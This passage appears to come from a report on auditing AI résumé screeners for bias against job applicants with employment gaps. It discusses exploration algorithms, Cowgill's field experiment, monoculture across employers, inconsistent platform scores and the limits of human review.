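A screener can pass every paired test and still treat people with gaps badly once it is in use, because real applicants may differ from the résumés the tester chose. If a local factory closes, for example, an employer may receive hundreds of applications from people who are out of work now, even though most of its test résumés had gaps that ended years ago. The tests also stop at the screener's output, so they don't show how recruiters react to a score or a summary. And because the test candidates are invented, the tests can't show whether the people a screener rejects would have done the job well.

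### Records and comparisons at each stage

For each application, the employer should keep the original file, the dates the parser extracted, the score, the rank and the summary the recruiter saw. It should also record which model, instructions and cut-off were in use that day. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in outcomes came from the applicants or from the software. The record should also include the recruiter's decision, the interview result and, for people hired, some measure of job performance. When a vendor changes the model, the employer should repeat its paired tests.

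The employer should use the original files to work out who has a gap, at least for a sample. If it relies on the parser's dates, it will count anyone whose job the parser missed as having a gap, and the error won't show in the records. Applicants can volunteer their sex, age group and any disability on a separate form that the employer keeps from both the screener and the recruiters.

These invented figures cover 10,000 applicants over six months. A long gap lasts more than a year, and each percentage is a share of the people in the row above.

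| Stage | No long gap | Long gap | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Passed the knock-out questions | 7,600 (95%) | 1,900 (95%) | 1.00 |
| Recommended by the screener | 1,520 (20%) | 361 (19%) | 0.95 |
| Interviewed | 608 (40%) | 87 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Offered a job | 152 (25%) | 26 (30%) | 1.20 |

The screener treats applicants with and without gaps almost alike, but among those it recommends, recruiters interview a much smaller share of the applicants with gaps. Recruiters may be reacting to the gap itself or to summaries that mention it without giving the reason. To find out which, the employer could leave gaps out of the summaries for a random half of the applications and compare interview rates.

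A check by sex alone can miss a disparity among applicants with long gaps. Suppose recruiters interview 40% of both women and men without long gaps, but only 48 of 240 women (20%) and 39 of 121 men (32%) with long gaps. Across all recommended applicants, 35% of women and 39% of men get an interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test, but among those with long gaps it is 0.62, which fails. A difference that large among applicants with long gaps would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

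The higher offer rate for people with gaps might mean that recruiters demand more of them before agreeing to an interview. With only 26 offers, the difference could also be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would not prove that recruiters apply a stricter standard, because the offer rate also depends on how many very strong candidates each group contains.

### An algorithm that explores

The table doesn't show how the 8,119 applicants who never reached a recruiter's shortlist would have performed. One way an employer can reduce this selective-labels problem is to choose some applicants for interviews because it knows little about them.

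Li and colleagues tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*. They treat hiring as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Their model gives each applicant the score

score = Ê(Y | X) + α × √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

The first term is the estimated chance that someone with features X would be hired if interviewed. The second is an exploration bonus, which grows as the applicant's features move away from the average, X̄. It grows most for features that have varied little, as measured by V, among the people whose outcomes the model has learned from. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval.

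Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a long gap, and 10 of the 1,000 people interviewed so far had one. Before multiplying by α, an applicant with a gap gets a bonus of 0.31 and an applicant without one gets 0.003. After 90 more interviews with people who have gaps, the bonus for applicants with gaps falls to 0.10, and their scores then depend much more on how those interviews went.

The data were 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in data science, business analysis and finance. The model started with the first two years of data, then went through the remaining 39,947 applications in batches of 100, learning from the results of each batch. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its picks, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters'. An estimated 27% of its picks would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters'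 and 32% of an ordinary supervised model's. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the features, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

The experiment used old records, so the model never decided who got an interview. It could learn only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. The 27% estimate assumes that applicants whom recruiters passed over would have done as well as interviewed applicants with the same recorded features. A stricter check covered people who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Of those with above-median exploration scores, 8.5% were hired, against 6.3% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

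According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, a rare work history can earn an applicant an exploration bonus. But the work-history features that Li and colleagues describe record things like finance jobs and experience at other Fortune 500 companies, and none measures a gap. The study therefore didn't test whether exploration helps people with gaps. A builder who wants it to help them would have to include gaps as a feature, at least when calculating the bonus.

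The choice of outcome also matters. The model learned from whether the company hired applicants, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 in the training period had performance ratings. If interviewers dislike gaps, a model that explores using this label will at first select more people with gaps for interviews, then select fewer after interviewers reject them.

### Cowgill's field experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a live experiment at a large company. The company trained a model on four years of applications for software-engineering jobs to predict who would receive an offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the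 candidates knew about the experiment.

The most informative candidates are those the model approved but the human screeners would have rejected. About 37% of them passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. This is a crude measure, although colleagues reviewed every contribution.

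Cowgill attributes the gains to nontraditional candidates, including people from less prestigious colleges and those with no referral or no previous work experience. The section on differences between groups is blank in the 2020 draft, so the paper doesn't show how much each group gained, and it doesn't report results for people with gaps. Someone returning after ten years in the trade and two years at home is a different case from someone who has never had a job.

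Cowgill's theory of why the model did better is more useful for understanding gaps. The training records counted everyone without an offer as a failure, even people who never had an interview. Suppose recruiters choose between one applicant with a gap and one without, and interview the applicant with the gap a fraction q of the time. If applicants with gaps pass interviews at rate p₁ and those without pass at rate p₀, the model learns to compare q × p₁ with (1 − q) × p₀.

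| True pass rates, gap and no gap | Recruiters pick the gap | What the model compares | Whom the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 40% of the time | 24% and 18% | The applicant with a gap |
| 60% and 30% | 25% of the time | 15% and 22.5% | The applicant without |
| 50% and 50% | 40% of the time | 20% and 30% | The applicant without |

In the first row, recruiters are biased but inconsistent enough for the model to learn that people with gaps do better. In the second, they are too consistent for that, and the model removes the one chance in four that people with gaps used to have. In the last row, the model turns a mild preference into a rule. This row is probably closest to the truth about gaps, since the little evidence on performance shows no clear difference. Cowgill's result is therefore encouraging for groups who are much better than recruiters think, but less so for people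 who are only as good as everyone else.

The experiment also can't show whether the model wrongly rejected anyone, because it randomized only the candidates the model had approved. The company wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find, so an extra interview for one person didn't take a place from another, whereas most employers have a fixed number of vacancies.

Cowgill also notes that a model can give a feature a negative weight and still help people who have that feature, if the recruiters it replaced penalized it more. An employer should therefore keep records of interview rates from before it adopted the screener. Without them, it might switch off a screener that penalizes gaps slightly and return applicants to recruiters who penalize them more.

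### What it costs to interview a random share

Suppose the invented firm interviews a random 100 of the 8,119 people turned down before the shortlist, and 8 receive offers. About a quarter of the firm's ordinary interviews lead to an offer, so those 8 offers would normally have taken about 32 interviews. The check therefore takes about 68 more interviews than usual, or about 200 hours of staff time at three hours each.

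In return, the firm learns that about 4% to 15% of the people it turned down, or roughly 330 to 1,200 people, would have passed. The range is wide, but it could reveal an expensive mistake to a firm that struggles to fill vacancies. The estimate costs little for an employer of this size, but a firm that makes three hires a year could hardly justify it.

A random draw of 100 candidates would include only about 20 with long gaps. To learn about gaps, the firm should draw equal numbers of candidates with and without them. It would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 20%. The draw should exclude anyone who lacks a legally required licence. Interviewers shouldn't know which candidates came from the draw, or they may not take them seriously.

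Choosing people just below the cut-off would lead to more hires but reveal nothing about people whom a gap penalty had pushed far down the list. A better way to save money is to replace the interview with a short work test, which a firm can give cheaply to hundreds of rejected applicants. The exploration bonus also finds promising people more efficiently than a random draw, but only the random draw gives a straightforward estimate of how many good applicants the screener misses.

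Employers can sometimes track what happens to rejected applicants without interviewing them. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews, tracked applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than recruiters did. Later employment is a risky measure for studying gaps because, if other employers also reject applicants with gaps, those applicants' later unemployment will make the original rejection look right.

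### When many employers use the same model

An employer's own records can't show what happens to applicants elsewhere. Suppose Helen Marsh applies to ten firms that each interview 10% of applicants like her. If the firms decide independently, she has a 35% chance of getting no interviews. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 90%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that sharing even parts of a system, such as training data or an underlying model, makes the same people more likely to fail everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed real applicants across employers and found 42 models from the assessment company pymetrics in use at more than one company. Applicants would have to apply to 25 jobs for fewer than 0.1% of them to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 jobs if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000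 applications to large American firms, the pattern of rejections was about what independent decisions would produce.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the same effect in language models. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which person to call for an interview. The prompts covered 76 occupations and used names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age. Each model judged every pair 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

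If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, only about 1% of candidates would have met that definition. The actual figure was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is partly good, because weaker candidates should lose more consistently. But exclusion also became more unequal across demographic groups, ranging from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards. The average rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35.

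Each candidate faced only one competitor, the same one for every model, so these figures don't mean that 17% of applicants would never find work. The models were also fairly small, and the experiment didn't vary résumé gaps. The age result may still be relevant because the older profiles had earlier graduation dates but the same work history as the younger versions. Some of the apparent age penalty could therefore be a reaction to missing years.

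If language models do share a bias against gaps, it could do more harm than a bias of the same average size that varied among recruiters, because applying elsewhere would no longer help. A vendor with many clients could notice this more easily than any one employer. It could compare how often similarly qualified applicants with and without gaps are rejected by every client they apply to. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match.

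### Identical CVs with different scores

Using the same software doesn't guarantee consistent treatment either. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria (*Humanless Resources*, 2026). Staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same CV. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection.

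Privacy International chose its own cut-offs for Talenteria, setting it to reject scores below 6 out of 10 and send those from 6 to 9 to interview (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Any employer that sets an automatic threshold would face the same problem with candidates who score near it. The tests used two people's CVs and free trial accounts, so they show that scores can vary but not how often real applicants lose an interview as a result.

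Talenteria (2026) replied that some variation is to be expected, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. That is true, and the recruiters in Li's data varied a great deal. But an employer can cheaply have software score a borderline CV five times and use the average, which it can't do with a recruiter. Rescoring a few hundred unchanged applications each month would also show whether a screener has become less consistent.

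Neither CV was used to test the effect of gaps. Still, if chance alone can move a candidate across the cut-off, an applicant with a gap can't tell from one rejection whether the gap was the cause. Only the pattern over many applications can show that.

### Applicants who adapt

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advertisements and the candidates' real work histories. Both platforms rated these above the CVs the candidates had written themselves, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Applicants who learn this have a good reason to let AI rewrite their résumés, and people with gaps have a further reason to leave out dates or list only years.

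As more applicants hide their gaps, a visible gap becomes evidence that the applicant was open about it or didn't know how to hide it. Suppose 25 of every 100 applicants have a long gap and 15 of them hide it. A gap penalty then falls only on the other 10, and one in six of the 90 applicants who seem to have no gap actually has one. If people who pay for careers advice are more likely to hide their gaps, the screener will partly sort applicants by whether they could afford advice.

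When applicants hide their gaps, the employer's records show fewer people with gaps being rejected, so the screener may look fairer even though it hasn't changed. An employer should track how many résumés give only years or no dates. It should also check whether scores still predict performance among recent hires, because wording that once distinguished good candidates may stop doing so when everyone uses the same AI tools.

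Trying to detect AI-written résumés is a poor response to hidden gaps, since an applicant who used AI to tidy the grammar may have told the truth. Leaving out months is also different from inventing a job. Employers can reduce the incentive to hide gaps by dropping the penalty for them, asking everyone for the same information and relying more on work tests. If a requirement depends on exact dates, the employer can check them before making an offer.

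### Human review and appeals

A person who has seen screening software's recommendation may simply follow it. Leaving the final decision to a person may therefore do less to address worries about the software than employers often suggest. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports on University of Washington research in which people went along with biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

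Cowgill's experiment measured the influence of the recommendation more directly. Screeners agreed with the model on 60% of the applications that candidates hadn't withdrawn when they didn't know its choice, and on 85% when they knew it had suggested an interview. Their answer could not cancel the interview, so they lost nothing by agreeing. The model had approved all these candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how often screeners would choose to interview someone it had rejected.

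Reviewers are sometimes right to follow the software. In the same experiment, the human screeners' ratings partly predicted who would pass the interview, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the model's score. A reviewer who sees the same résumé as the software and shares the earlier recruiters' dislike of gaps may make its decisions worse. Review is more likely to help when the reviewer has information the software lacked, such as a corrected date or the result of a work test.

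The timing of review also matters. *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, reports that employers tend to use automated scoring early, before any direct human contact. A recruiter who reviews only the shortlist won't see the applicants the screener wrongly left off.

An employer can measure whether its reviewers correct errors by mixing 50 applications with known faults, such as a job the parser missed, into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the score and regularly read a random sample of rejections. They also need to be able to change the result. When Privacy International tested Talenteria, recruiters couldn't edit the AI's interview score. The company says it has since let recruiters override its match scores.

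Appeals are a weaker check, because few rejected applicants know why they were turned down. If 20 of 8,000 rejected people appeal and 10 succeed, the 50% success rate overstates the screener's error rate, since the people who appealed had probably spotted something wrong. Reviewing a random sample of rejections gives a much better estimate.

Letting applicants correct the facts before the screener scores their résumés would prevent some of these appeals. After Marsh uploads her résumé, the employer could show her the dates the parser extracted and ask her to confirm them. If the parser recorded that her first payroll job ended in January 2022 instead of March, she could fix the date in a few seconds. After a rejection, she would first have to guess that the date was the problem.
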